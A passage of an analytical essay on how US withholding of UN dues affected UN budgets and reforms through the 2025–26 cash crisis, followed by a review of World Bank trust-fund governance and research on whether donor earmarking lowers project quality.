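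The Assembly offered something less. In December 1986 it agreed that a committee should settle the outline of each budget by consensus before the secretary-general drew it up, and members began adopting the budget itself by consensus too. Since any member can break a consensus, the United States, the largest payer, gained something close to a veto over the total. But the Assembly could still outvote it, as it did in December 2007, when it adopted a budget with only the United States voting against.

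Withholding was the main reason the Assembly adopted the consensus procedure. The Assembly did so sixteen months after the amendment, while the UN was short of cash, and the procedure dealt with the complaint that Congress had made. Some tightening would probably have come anyway, since Japan, another large payer, had already proposed a group of experts to review how the UN spent its money.

Withholding has also left the UN with a lasting delay in US payments. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports that the State Department still pays its dues on a deferred basis as a result of withholding under President Reagan. Because the American fiscal year starts in October, the largest payment tends to reach the UN late in the year even when relations are good.

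Olof Palme, the prime minister of Sweden, responded differently to the same dispute. In October 1985, at the UN's fortieth anniversary, he proposed cutting the ceiling on any one member's share to around 10 per cent so that the UN would depend less on any one member. If a 10 per cent ceiling were applied to the 2026 scale, the United States and China would each pay 10 per cent, and the other members' bills would rise by about 38 per cent to cover the 22 percentage points those two no longer paid. Australia would pay $97 million instead of $70 million.

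The American bill would fall from $759 million to $345 million. If the United States then refused to pay, the UN would lose less than half of what it would lose now, though still more than the $250 million in its main reserve. Members did not adopt Palme's idea, and most would have paid more under it. The US government would have saved the most but did not press for it, perhaps because a smaller share would have weakened its claim to a larger say.

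### An inspector, a cap and a discount

In 1994 Congress demanded that the UN have an independent inspector and charge the United States a smaller share of the peacekeeping budget. It withheld part of that year's dues until the UN had an inspector, and the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services within three months. The concession was easy because the office cost little and other governments wanted one too. On the second demand, Congress capped American payments at 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, although the UN was billing the United States for about 30 per cent.

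More than thirty years later, the cap is still law and the UN still bills above it. The UN's rate is now 26.14 per cent, so the cap alone adds about $61 million a year to the arrears. About $328 million in arrears from before 2001 was still unpaid when Blanchfield reviewed peacekeeping finance for Congress in *United Nations Issues*.

The American share of peacekeeping costs has fallen from 28.4 per cent in 2015, but hardly because of the cap. Yeo (2026), in *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign*, credits American diplomats with negotiating it down, though his organisation lobbies for US support of the UN. On a rough calculation, at least half of the drop comes from China's larger share of the UN's regular budget. Poorer members get discounts on their peacekeeping bills, and the five permanent members of the Security Council cover the cost in proportion to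 their regular-budget shares. China's regular-budget share has risen from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent since 2015, so it now covers far more of the discounts.

By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than a billion dollars, by the UN's count, and was close to losing its General Assembly vote. In November 1999 Congress passed a law, named after the senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, that offered more than $900 million in three instalments, each tied to conditions. The main conditions were that the US share be capped at 22 per cent of the regular budget and 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs.

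In December 2000 the Assembly cut the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent. Many members had already fixed their national budgets for 2001, so the media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the first year's difference. Congress then accepted a peacekeeping rate of about 28 per cent instead of 25, and released the largest instalment soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The three-point cut in its share of the budget is the clearest success of American withholding, worth about $104 million a year on the 2026 budget. The ceiling on a member's share had come down before without large arrears, so it might have fallen again in some later year anyway. But in 2000 the American economy was booming, and the other members had little reason to charge the country less except to recover the money it owed. The United States won the cut by offering to pay part of that debt. In 1996 it had lost its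 seat on the UN's committee of budget specialists for the first time. The UN had kept going by using peacekeeping cash, which delayed its payments to the countries that had sent troops.

Withholding money over Palestinian membership has won the United States no concession from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Laws from the 1990s forbid American payments to any UN body that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying, but UNESCO kept Palestine as a member. American officials could not offer to resume payment in return for a smaller concession, because the law allowed it only if Palestine left. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Yeo says that China, by then the largest funder, used its position to steer the agency towards training programmes in countries that had joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure scheme. The United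 States rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. The laws may have deterred other agencies, such as the WHO, from admitting Palestine, but that is hard to show.

### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

In the earlier rounds Congress wrote its demands into law, but this time the administration stopped paying first. On 4 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day review of American membership in all international organisations, and officials held back most payments while it ran. The United States paid nothing towards its regular-budget dues in 2025. According to Yeo, the administration also cancelled about $2 billion that Congress had approved for the UN.

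By the end of the year the UN had collected 76.7 per cent of the dues for its regular budget, and members owed it a record $1.57 billion. That is nearly 45 per cent of a year's assessments, up from about 15 per cent a decade earlier, according to NDTV (2026). The totals below jump each January, when the UN bills its members for the new year.

| Date | Unpaid by all members, regular budget | Unpaid by the United States |
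|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $760 million | not given separately |
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion | about 95% of the total |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion | $2.04 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion |

The UN is not allowed to borrow from banks, so it spends less when cash runs short. Staff pay takes about 70 per cent of the regular budget, which leaves little else to cut quickly. In December 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the UN was leaving posts empty regardless of priority because it had no money to replace staff who had left, according to *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (Mishra, 2025).

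In late January 2026 the UN Secretary-General wrote to all members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July. Earlier shortages had come from late payment, but this time, he wrote, governments had formally announced that they would not pay. A UN official said that the headquarters might have to close by August and that the September meeting of world leaders might not take place (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*).

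Neither happened. The United States paid $160 million in February. By 30 April members had paid 51.4 per cent of the year's dues, the highest share by that date in twenty years, but the UN's management chief, Catherine Pollard, said the cash would last only until mid-August (United Nations, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, 2026). Around the start of June, Japan paid $222 million in dues and China paid $844 million for peacekeeping, and the UN's spokesman stopped giving a date for when the cash would run out. Guterres had every reason to stress the danger, but the shortage was real, as the UN had entered the year with its reserves spent.

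China's habit of paying late widened the gap. At the end of April it still owed $429 million for the regular budget and $870 million for peacekeeping. In a normal year the reserves would cover such a delay, but with them gone and the United States not paying, the UN had to slow its work until China paid.

### The rule that refunded money the UN never had

The UN had to credit unspent budget money against members' later bills, which deepened the shortage. *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* (Ellmers, 2026) gives an example. If members approve a budget of $1 billion and the UN spends $900 million, it must credit them $100 million, even if they paid in only $800 million.

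The effect compounds over several years. In a simple example, the UN has a budget of $1,000 million a year and no reserves, one member owes 22 per cent of the budget and never pays, and refunds come one year later.

1. In the first year the other members pay $780 million. The UN spends it all, which leaves $220 million of the budget unspent.
2. In the second year the UN credits that $220 million to all members according to their shares. The paying members get $172 million of it, so they pay $608 million. The other $48 million reduces the non-payer's debt.
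3. In the third year the unspent part is $392 million, the paying members' credit is $305 million, and they pay $475 million.
4. In the fourth year they pay $370 million.

Each year the UN receives 78 per cent of what it received the year before. The non-payer never withholds more than 22 per cent, but by the fourth year the UN has lost 63 per cent of its income, mostly through refunds to members who paid in full. In practice, refunds come later than this and members can approve smaller budgets, so the decline is slower.

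In early 2026 the UN gave members credits for $227 million that it had never collected, and took another $72 million off the debts of members in arrears. The United States, as the largest contributor, gets the largest credits whether or not it has paid. Without a change, the UN would have had to give back about $1.3 billion in 2027, more than $400 million from the regular budget and the rest from peacekeeping.

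Some governments wanted to keep the rule. In PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026), Eugene Chen, a former UN budget official, said that states that pay in full see the credits as their own money. Some feared that letting the UN keep it would punish them and make non-payment normal. Russia suggested penalizing the debtors instead, by limiting the hiring of their nationals and new contracts with their companies. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China proposed a three-year suspension for credits that arose from non-payment. The United States proposed a five-year trial.

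The Assembly settled on a four-year period during which the UN returns only money it has received (Human Rights Watch, 2026). If a member withholds 22 per cent of the budget, the loss now stays at 22 per cent. The American delegation thus supported a change that makes American withholding less destructive. It may have wanted to shrink the UN without making it insolvent.

### The $725 million

American officials have been open about using the dues as leverage. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, wrote in January that "the days of blank checks to the UN are over". In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the government would keep using the fees "that they claim we owe" to get reform, but he did not name a specific reform.

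A more exact list had leaked in April. Brunnstrom (2026), in *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues*, relays a report by Devex on two diplomatic notes that asked for nine "quick-hit" reforms in return for more money. They included:

- an overhaul of UN pensions;
- an end to long-distance business-class travel for all mid-level professionals and some senior staff;
- fewer senior posts;
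- a 10 per cent cut to long-standing peacekeeping missions that the US government considers ineffective;
- a bar on Chinese payments into a discretionary fund in the secretary-general's office.

China replied that the UN's largest contributor had caused the crisis by not paying.

On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it would pay the UN $850 million, made up of $725 million for the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reports that some Republicans objected because they thought the notices did too little about UN staffing, positions they regarded as ideological, and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN received $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and the $725 million on 15 September.

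In public, officials attached only the general condition that payments depended on continued reform. The UN had partly met some of the April demands. Members had agreed in December 2025 to review pay and start modernising the pension fund. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the new peacekeeping budget at $5.1 billion, down from $5.4 billion. There is no public sign that the UN agreed to refuse the Chinese money.

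Article 19, which takes away a member's General Assembly vote once it owes two years' dues, explains the size of the September payments better than the reforms do. At 2026 rates the United States owes $759 million a year for the regular budget and $1.41 billion for peacekeeping, so two years' dues come to about $4.3 billion. The payments cut its debt from roughly $5.1 billion to about $4.3 billion. The UN makes the official calculation at the start of each year and may count some items differently, but its spokesman said the United States was "no longer in jeopardy of falling under Article 19 for 2027", according to The Straits Times' *US pays $926 million to UN* (the headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars).

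The threat to the American vote in the Assembly concerned 2027, not the session that opened that month, so the government could have waited until December to pay. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment while world leaders were in New York, or to spend the money before its fiscal year ended on 30 September. The payment was very close to the minimum needed to keep the vote. Even Schaefer, who wants the government to bargain hard, does not think losing that vote would be a disaster, because the United States would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council. Article 19 probably did bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also lets a government stay almost two years behind on its dues indefinitely.

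### The order to leave 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations and other bodies, saying they worked against American interests. The decision was the main result of a review he had ordered in February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), 31 of the 66 belong to the UN system, including the climate convention, the trade and development body UNCTAD, UN Women and the UN Democracy Fund.

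Leaving some of these bodies does not end a state's obligation to help fund them. States join the climate convention by treaty and can quit it, but UNCTAD is part of the UN, and members pay its core costs through the regular budget. The United States would still owe 22 per cent of those costs if it stopped attending UNCTAD meetings. To avoid paying, it would have to either withhold that part of its dues or persuade the General Assembly to close UNCTAD.

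Schaefer thinks the decisions are defensible but criticises how the administration made them. It gave little or no reason for leaving most of the bodies, so it did not tell them what they might change to keep the United States as a member. It had also announced decisions on only about a quarter of the organisations that the United States had funded over the previous decade, and the rest did not know whether they would get money. He argues that the delay has weakened American influence, because an organisation can plan for a late payment more easily than for no payment.

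### What withholding bought this time

The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while the 177 members with the smallest assessments together pay 19.4 per cent, and each member has one vote. Schaefer argues that when the United States cannot win a vote on spending, it has only its money to bargain with. He says withholding has historically been the most effective way to force budget restraint and better oversight on members who do not care about either.

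Withholding brought results in 2025. On 30 December the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, a cut of $270 million from the year before and the largest in the UN's history. It also abolished about 2,900 posts. Guterres had proposed cutting spending by 15 per cent, and the members approved about half of that. Yeo cites the same savings as proof that the UN is cooperating, and asks Congress to pay in return.

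Withholding probably caused most of this cut. The regular budget had been growing, and Guterres proposed his deepest savings when the UN could not spend even what members had approved. His reform programme dates from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, so it is hard to treat as a decision Guterres made independently. Secretaries-general launch reforms every five to ten years, so something like the current review might have begun anyway. But a review of old mandates, the tasks that members have given the UN, came to nothing after 2005, and without the cash shortage members would have been much less likely to accept nearly 3,000 job losses.

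The United States gains little financially. Its 22 per cent share of a $270 million cut is about $59 million a year, a little over half of what it saves on the same budget from the lower ceiling set in 2000.

Some of the gains that Schaefer credits to American pressure did not depend on dues. The Security Council agreed to end the UN force in Lebanon, backed a new force against gangs in Haiti and endorsed Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza. Richard Gowan, an analyst whom Schaefer quotes, attributes the Council's compliance to American threats to use the veto and penalise other governments, and to fear that Trump might abandon the UN. Unpaid dues may have strengthened that fear, but the United States has its veto whether or not it pays.

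The critics' counter-evidence is also weaker than they present it, because it shows that the UN can reform without withholding but not that paying causes reform. Yeo points to reforms that the UN made while the United States was mostly paying. The cost per peacekeeper fell by 18 per cent between 2010 and 2015, and in 2016 the Security Council strengthened the secretary-general's power to send home units that commit widespread sexual abuse. Yeo adds that the peacekeeping budget has fallen from $8.3 billion to $5.38 billion in ten years, but much of the drop came from closing large missions such as those in Darfur and Mali.

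His claims about how withholding dues has hurt the United States are better supported. The shortage of money forced the UN to pull more than 13,000 troops and police out of its peacekeeping missions. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went from nearly 10,500 soldiers at the beginning of 2025 to just over 8,100. Guterres says it needs another 1,500 to 2,500 to fully monitor a ceasefire in a conflict that Trump's own peace agreement was meant to end. When the United States asked the Security Council to approve the force for Haiti, China cited the American arrears to question whether the force would be funded.

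The US government has trouble measuring what it has gained by withholding dues. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the office responsible for UN reform "struggled to identify practical performance indicators". Congress had asked for written agreements that would let American auditors see the accounts of every organisation it funds. By June the State Department had signed none with a UN body, so withholding had so far achieved nothing on that demand.

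Across the forty years, withholding worked best when Congress published a specific demand and promised money for meeting it, as in 1999. Schaefer draws much the same conclusion and urges Congress to write the conditions for paying today's arrears into law. That would make the bargain clearer, but it would also confirm to other large payers that dues are negotiable. China, which now owes a fifth of the regular budget, could then make demands too.

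Little has changed since September. On 13 October Guterres proposed a 2027 budget 1.2 per cent smaller than this year's, but *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, reports that savings alone will not end the cash crisis. In mid-November a Russian deputy foreign minister complained to Russian state media about the American arrears, which Sputnik's *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026) put at about $4 billion. The Assembly usually adopts the next year's budget in the last days of December, and Guterres leaves office on the 31st. Unless the United States makes another payment first, its 2027 bill of about $750 million will bring its regular-budget debt back to around $2 billion, where it stood in April.

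## Who controls a trust fund, and does donor control make the work worse?

In the 1990s the United States also withheld money from the World Bank, which lends to the governments of poor and middle-income countries, to press for reforms there. Other donors set up a trust fund to cover the gap. The Bank had held trust funds since 1960, when several donors pooled money for the Indus Basin Project in Pakistan, but made little use of them for the next thirty years. Heinzel and Reinsberg (*Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, 2024) trace the boom in trust funds to the dispute with the United States. By the late 1990s, they write, donors had found that these funds also gave them more influence over how the Bank spent their money.

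The average number of trust funds available to a recipient country has grown more than fifteenfold since the end of the Cold War. According to the World Bank (2024), donors paid $6.5 billion into its trust funds in the year to June 2024, and the funds held $19.1 billion at the end of that year. Trust funds also pay for nearly two thirds of the Bank's advisory and analytical work, so they affect what the Bank tells governments as well as what it builds.

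### From agreement to refund

A trust fund may have a single donor or pool money from several, and the Bank calls the pooled kind a multi-donor trust fund. Both kinds begin inside the Bank, where staff talk to likely donors, write a concept note and get their managers' approval. The Bank then signs an administration agreement with each donor. The agreement sets out the fund's objective, the kinds of activity it may pay for, its governing committee, if any, and the date when its spending must end.

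All donors to a pooled fund agree to the same terms for using the money, and no donor can change them alone. For example, one arrangement between the World Bank and Canada's former aid agency allowed changes to its annexes only if every donor to the fund consented.

The Bank refuses gifts that can be spent only on goods or services from particular countries, and gifts that would give the donor an unfair advantage. It checks corporate donors more closely than governments, and it takes no gifts from individuals.

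After signing, donors pay when the Bank asks. The Bank pools and invests their gifts, and it generally commits only cash it has already received. This weakens donors' power to interrupt, because a donor that stops paying can prevent new grants but has much less effect on those already signed. The UN, by contrast, plans its spending on dues that may arrive late or not at all.

Most of the World Bank's trust funds now belong to umbrella programmes, which the Bank introduced in their present form in 2020 to replace many small, custom-made funds. Each programme has a Partnership Council that covers all its funds. Under the Bank's governance guidance, every donor has a seat on the council and the Bank chairs it. The council usually meets once a year to advise on priorities and review progress. Donors also endorse a yearly work plan and budget for the fund they pay into, and Bank staff choose the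 projects within that plan.

Decisions need consensus, which the Bank defines as no member blocking the proposal. A donor that dislikes a proposal can abstain and have its reservations recorded in the minutes. If a donor blocks one item, the Bank keeps negotiating that item and carries on with the rest.

In 2024, about 86 per cent of the funds' spending went to projects carried out by others, typically governments, under grant agreements with the Bank. The other 14 per cent paid for the Bank's own work, such as research and advice. The grants are subject to the Bank's usual rules on procurement, financial management and environmental and social harm, and recipients must have their accounts independently audited. Donors can track the money on a secure website and receive a yearly progress report. When a pooled fund closes, the Bank returns any remaining money to donors in proportion to their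 contributions.

### Who sits on the council of FoodSystems 2030

FoodSystems 2030 is an umbrella programme that helps governments redirect farm subsidies towards practices that do less environmental damage. Eleven donors have contributed $300 million: Germany, the Gates Foundation, the European Commission, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Ireland, Israel, Denmark, Japan, Norway and New Zealand. Under the Bank's rules, all eleven have a seat on the programme's Partnership Council, which the Bank chairs. The Bank applies the same governance rules to private donors as to governments, so the Gates Foundation, whose grants have done much to shape the WHO's work, sits on the council on the same terms as Germany or Japan.

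The programme has given grants to Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia, Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania, but none of them has a right to a seat on its committee. In a fund that serves a single country, that country may join the committee or even co-chair it. In a programme that serves many countries, the Bank, in consultation with the donors, may invite some of them to attend, but they do not take part in decisions.

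Recipient countries have a voice on the Bank's Executive Board, where directors represent all the member countries, although votes mostly follow shareholdings. The board approved the general policy on trust funds, but Heinzel and Reinsberg say that the board does not control the projects those funds pay for, so staff answer directly to the donors. When a trust fund adds to an ordinary Bank loan, the loan still goes to the board.

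It is unclear how much oversight this removes. The same two scholars describe the board's role in ordinary projects as fairly limited, since it often just accepts what staff propose. Poorer countries probably lose more from having no say in a fund's purpose than from the lack of a board vote on each project.

### Funds that the Bank only holds

In a financial intermediary fund, such as the Global Concessional Financing Facility, the World Bank is mainly a treasurer, and the fund's own committee usually decides how to spend the money. These funds are larger than the Bank's other trust funds. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds Financial Snapshot, Fiscal 2024* (2024) puts contributions for the year at $10.6 billion, including $4.5 billion to the Global Fund, and the money held in trust at $37.2 billion. More than $9 billion went to agencies outside the World Bank Group.

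The World Bank's operational policies apply to a trust fund's projects only if the Bank also carries them out, according to *World Bank trust funds* (2015), a guide by the watchdog group Bretton Woods Project. Otherwise, the agencies that run the projects apply their own safeguards.

| | Single-donor fund | Pooled fund | Financial intermediary fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guides spending | The donor and the Bank, unless they fixed the projects at the start | A council of donors, with the Bank as chair | Usually the fund's own committee |
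| Who picks projects | Bank staff | Bank staff | Usually the fund's own committee |
| Whose safeguards apply | The Bank's | The Bank's | Those of the agency that runs the project |
| What the Bank's board decides | The general policy on trust funds | The general policy on trust funds | Whether to create the fund and act as its trustee |

The Bank's board approved the Clean Technology Fund (CTF), for example, in July 2008, but under the *Governance Framework for the CTF* (2025), a separate Trust Fund Committee governs it. Contributor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on that committee, so recipients have far more say than they do in FoodSystems 2030, though the Bank has less.

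The fund for rebuilding Gaza shows how little a trustee may control. When the World Bank asked its directors to approve the fund, it told them that a UN Security Council resolution had called on it to help finance reconstruction, including through a trust fund "governed by donors". The money was to go to Trump's Board of Peace. The Bank, which was then trustee to 27 intermediary funds, said it would only move money in and out on the Board's instructions, and that the Board alone would answer for how it spent the money (World Bank, 2025).

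The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported analysts' concerns that the Board's chairman had unchecked authority over its budget and that the Bank's limited role left the spending without oversight. When protesters disrupted his speech in April, the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, pointed to the Security Council's request (Shalal, 2026).

As of May 2026, nobody had deposited any money in the fund, according to an unnamed source cited in the Washington Examiner's *Board of Peace won’t ‘hoard’ $1 billion pledges as lump sum* (2026). The Board of Peace disputed the report's tone, but it accepted that donors had not used the fund and said it was receiving money by other routes. The fund carries the Bank's name, although the Bank does not control it.

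### "Trojan multilateralism"

Some suspect that trust funds look multilateral but are run by their donors. In 2013 Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods, two scholars of global governance, gave this suspicion its best-known name, "Trojan multilateralism". As Daugirdas explains the term, a multilateral appearance hides the dominance of individual donors' goals and interests.

Much about the Bank's trust funds fits that description. A fund uses the staff, expertise and reputation of an institution that belongs to nearly every country, but donors negotiate its purpose with the Bank before it is created, and members that pay nothing usually have no vote on its plans afterwards. There is also some evidence that donors' interests affect where the money goes. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2023) cites earlier research by Reinsberg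 and others which found that small trust funds tend to support middle-income countries. Those countries are more commercially attractive to donors than the poorest ones, which presumably need grants more.

Defenders of trust funds reply that pooling dilutes any one donor's influence. Once the Bank has mixed the gifts, nobody can trace whose money paid for what. A donor to a pooled fund may state a nonbinding preference for a theme or region, but it cannot attach a sum or percentage to that preference, name a particular project, or list countries or subjects it does not want to fund. Deciding by consensus also gives a small donor the same formal standing as a large one. And where recipients have seats on the governing body, as in the Clean Technology Fund, donors can't make decisions alone.

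These protections are weaker in practice. World Bank policy forbids earmarks inside a trust fund, but Heinzel and Reinsberg report that staff often try to honour donors' requests informally, a habit called "notional earmarking". The Bank's *Guidance on Managing Targeted Funding for Umbrella 2.0 Programs* assures donors that they have several ways to influence a programme even when they pool their money. A donor whose laws or budget rules prevent pooling may be able to open an associated fund within the programme, which accounts for its contribution separately. In exceptional cases, all the donors to a pooled fund can ask the Bank to transfer money to another body. The donors then approve each transfer, and the Bank does not supervise what happens to the money.

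Pooling protects a fund from a single overbearing donor but gives no say to countries that do not pay, whereas recipient seats do. A council of eleven rich donors may be balanced among its members and still leave out Malawi. So Sridhar and Woods are largely right about who decides what a fund is for, at least where recipients have no seats. Their argument is weaker for individual projects, which Bank staff choose and no single donor to a pooled fund can formally dictate.

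### 7,571 projects

Researchers can test whether donor control also makes the work worse, because development banks rate their projects when they finish them. Heinzel and colleagues collected ratings for 7,571 projects run between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money came from earmarked contributions, and compared earmarked projects with those that used only core money, meaning members' general contributions.

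Reinsberg and Siauwijaya expected earmarked projects to do worse because looking after donors leaves staff less time to solve problems in the field, and donors' conditions make it harder for staff to change a project that is going badly. They note that the WHO alone wrote 2,301 interim and 699 final reports to individual donors in 2016.

Heinzel and colleagues used a rating that runs from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). It measures how well the lending organisation designed and supervised a project, not whether the project achieved its goals. At the World Bank, an internal evaluation group sets the rating. To make projects more comparable, the researchers controlled for differences between countries, sectors and approval years.

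| Organisation | Projects | Difference in rating for earmarked projects | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| IFAD | 251 | +0.20 | No |
| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |
| All five together | 7,571 | −0.06 | Yes |

These differences are small, except at the African Development Bank, where the sample is small. A gap of 0.06 or 0.07 on a six-point scale is about what would result if one earmarked project in fifteen were rated a full grade lower. The World Bank's figure is also only just distinguishable from zero. Since that bank supplies more than four fifths of the projects, the overall result mainly reflects its projects.

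IFAD's rating shows the opposite pattern. Heinzel and colleagues think its earmarked funding works differently because members can give core money flexibly, without having to match one another's shares. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and with 251 projects the difference could be due to chance.

### The instrumental-variable test

A plain comparison can mislead if donors choose their projects for reasons that also affect the ratings. Heinzel and colleagues worried especially about pet projects, which donors back for political reasons regardless of how well they are likely to go. So they used an instrumental variable, something that changes the chance that a project is earmarked but does not otherwise affect its rating. They based theirs on the 17 types of loan that the World Bank used in those years, since donors like some types much more than others. Trust funds supported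 about 80 per cent of traditional investment loans but only about 35 per cent of loans for policy reform.

1. For each project, they calculated what share of the loans of the same type approved in the same year were earmarked.
2. They used that share to predict whether the project was earmarked.
3. They compared the ratings using only this predicted part of earmarking, which should not depend on the merits of the individual project.
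4. Because some types of loan produce better-rated projects than others, they also allowed for the average rating of other projects of that type.

The gap grew to between 0.45 and 0.47 points, six or seven times the first estimate. The margin of error also grew. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the larger estimate runs from about 0.06 to 0.88 points, so it does not rule out the small gap in the plain comparison. The researchers calculate that the result would hold unless some other influence of loan type accounted for about 15 per cent of the effect. That is a fairly small margin, since types of loan differ in many ways that an average rating may not capture.

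The evidence on cost is stronger. The researchers had the Bank's yearly spending on supervision for 3,093 projects and found that earmarked projects cost about one and a half times as much to supervise as comparable core-funded ones. This fits their explanation closely, because staff have to spend time on the extra reporting. The instrumental-variable estimate is much less believable, because it implies that earmarking multiplies supervision costs by about twenty and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

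The finding on quality disappears when the measure is whether projects achieved their goals instead of how well the Bank did its part. It also weakens if a "moderately satisfactory" rating counts as a success. Projects in which donors paid alongside the Bank, without going through a trust fund, showed no loss of quality, though they also cost more.

The loss also seems larger in loans that support a government's budget than in investment projects. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that the Bank can protect an investment project by assigning more staff time to it, but that this is harder with budget loans, which are short and largely run by the borrower. If they are right, control mostly costs donors money, and quality suffers when the Bank cannot spend more on supervision.

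### Slower growth and weaker management

Heinzel and Reinsberg then examined whether earmarking affects people's incomes. They studied World Bank projects from 1995 to 2014 that aimed at economic growth, dividing the map into squares 50 kilometres wide and comparing how output changed in squares with and without a project. Core-funded projects raised a square's output by 3 to 10.3 per cent, depending on the method, and trust-funded projects raised it by 1.6 to 5.5 per cent, about half as much.

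This matters more than a small drop in an internal grade, and it does not rely on the Bank's opinion of its own staff. But even the less effective projects helped. The paper's advice that donors give more core money is good if they would give the same amount without earmarks. But earmarked money has mostly come on top of core funding, so for some places the alternative may have been no project.

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya studied whole organisations instead of projects, using 64 assessments of 32 international organisations, made from 2009 to 2021 by a network of 22 governments that reviews the bodies its members fund. Where the earmarked share of funding was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the score for planning, management and learning was more than a third of a standard deviation lower. They found no such relationship for the results score. One assessment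 in their sample linked earmarked money at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, to heavy use of short-term contracts and a risk of staff burnout.

With only 32 organisations, their study can't separate the effect of earmarking very well from other differences between organisations, such as those between a bank and a relief agency. The assessors also represent donor governments and may notice administrative trouble more readily than distorted priorities. Still, all three studies found some drawback to earmarking, and the evidence is most consistent about how organisations run their work. The evidence on results is mixed, since earmarking made no difference to ratings of whether projects met their goals but was associated with much lower local growth.

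### Do donors pick harder projects, or friendlier organisations?

Donors do not earmark projects at random, and their choices could bias these studies in either direction. Some earmarked projects are probably harder, because donors sometimes use earmarks to pilot risky new ideas, and trust funds let the Bank work in war zones and in countries that have fallen behind on their debts. If difficult work attracts earmarks, then in a simple comparison earmarking would appear to cause failures that would have happened anyway. Heinzel and colleagues controlled for pilots and for the country, but two projects in the same country and sector can still differ greatly in difficulty.

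The instrumental-variable test is evidence against the idea that donors choose harder projects. If they did, correcting for that choice should have narrowed the gap, but the gap became much larger. Donors may instead prefer promising projects, which would hide part of the harm that earmarking does. Or the loan types may affect ratings in some way that the researchers did not control for. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

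Donors seem to reward successful organisations with earmarked money. Aid records from 1990 to 2020 show that organisations received more earmarked funding after outside evaluators praised their results, while their core funding hardly changed. Heavily earmarked organisations would therefore tend to be ones that were already performing well, so Reinsberg and Siauwijaya's study, which found no link between earmarking and results, may have missed some harm.

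Donors also tend to delegate more to organisations that already share their preferences, as Heinzel and colleagues note from earlier research. This makes influence hard to measure, because an office that takes a government's money and agrees with its policies may have agreed with them beforehand. The money can still change the outcome, since it lets that office hire more staff and publish more than an office that disagrees. Detecting a change in an office's position would require observing it before and after a donor arrives, leaves or makes a threat. Ban Ki-moon's decision to drop the Saudi-led coalition from a UN list is such a case, and it is rare because he explained his reasons in public.

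The three studies measured how well the World Bank and other bodies ran projects, how much the projects cost and what they achieved, but not whether earmarks influence an organisation's decisions. A project can be cheap, well run and good for growth while the organisation softens its standards to please its donors. A world AI enforcer would run few such projects and would mostly write rules and judge whether members had followed them.

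### Standards and judgements

Daugirdas thinks earmarked money is most dangerous in that kind of work. She worries that staff who judge members will censor themselves, and that a donor may want standards to favour a powerful industry at home. Even the suspicion of this can do damage, because governments and companies are less likely to follow a standard if they think somebody bought it.

The WHO's record gives some support to her fear of self-censorship. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for not sharing information sooner. Members then revised the rules on disease outbreaks and required later directors-general to report on how states were carrying them out. Those reports give figures without naming countries, and the WHO posts its analysis of particular violations on a website closed to the public. Daugirdas says that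 reliance on gifts may help to explain this caution. But the WHO's need for governments' cooperation in the next outbreak may explain it equally well, and Brundtland's criticism departed from the organisation's long habit of quiet diplomacy.

The UN's human rights office is a counterexample. Voluntary contributions supplied 63 per cent of its $179 million budget in 2019, yet the high commissioner who leads it often criticises governments, including large ones. In 2018 the office condemned American immigration policy, and the US ambassador objected. Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, then high commissioner, announced in 2017 that he would not seek a second term because campaigning for one might mean "bending a knee in supplication". He worried that seeking governments' votes would threaten his independence, and Daugirdas reasons that asking the same governments for money would carry a similar risk. The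 office's record suggests that an organisation with a clear duty to criticise governments can keep doing so while depending heavily on gifts, at least under a leader willing to give up the job.

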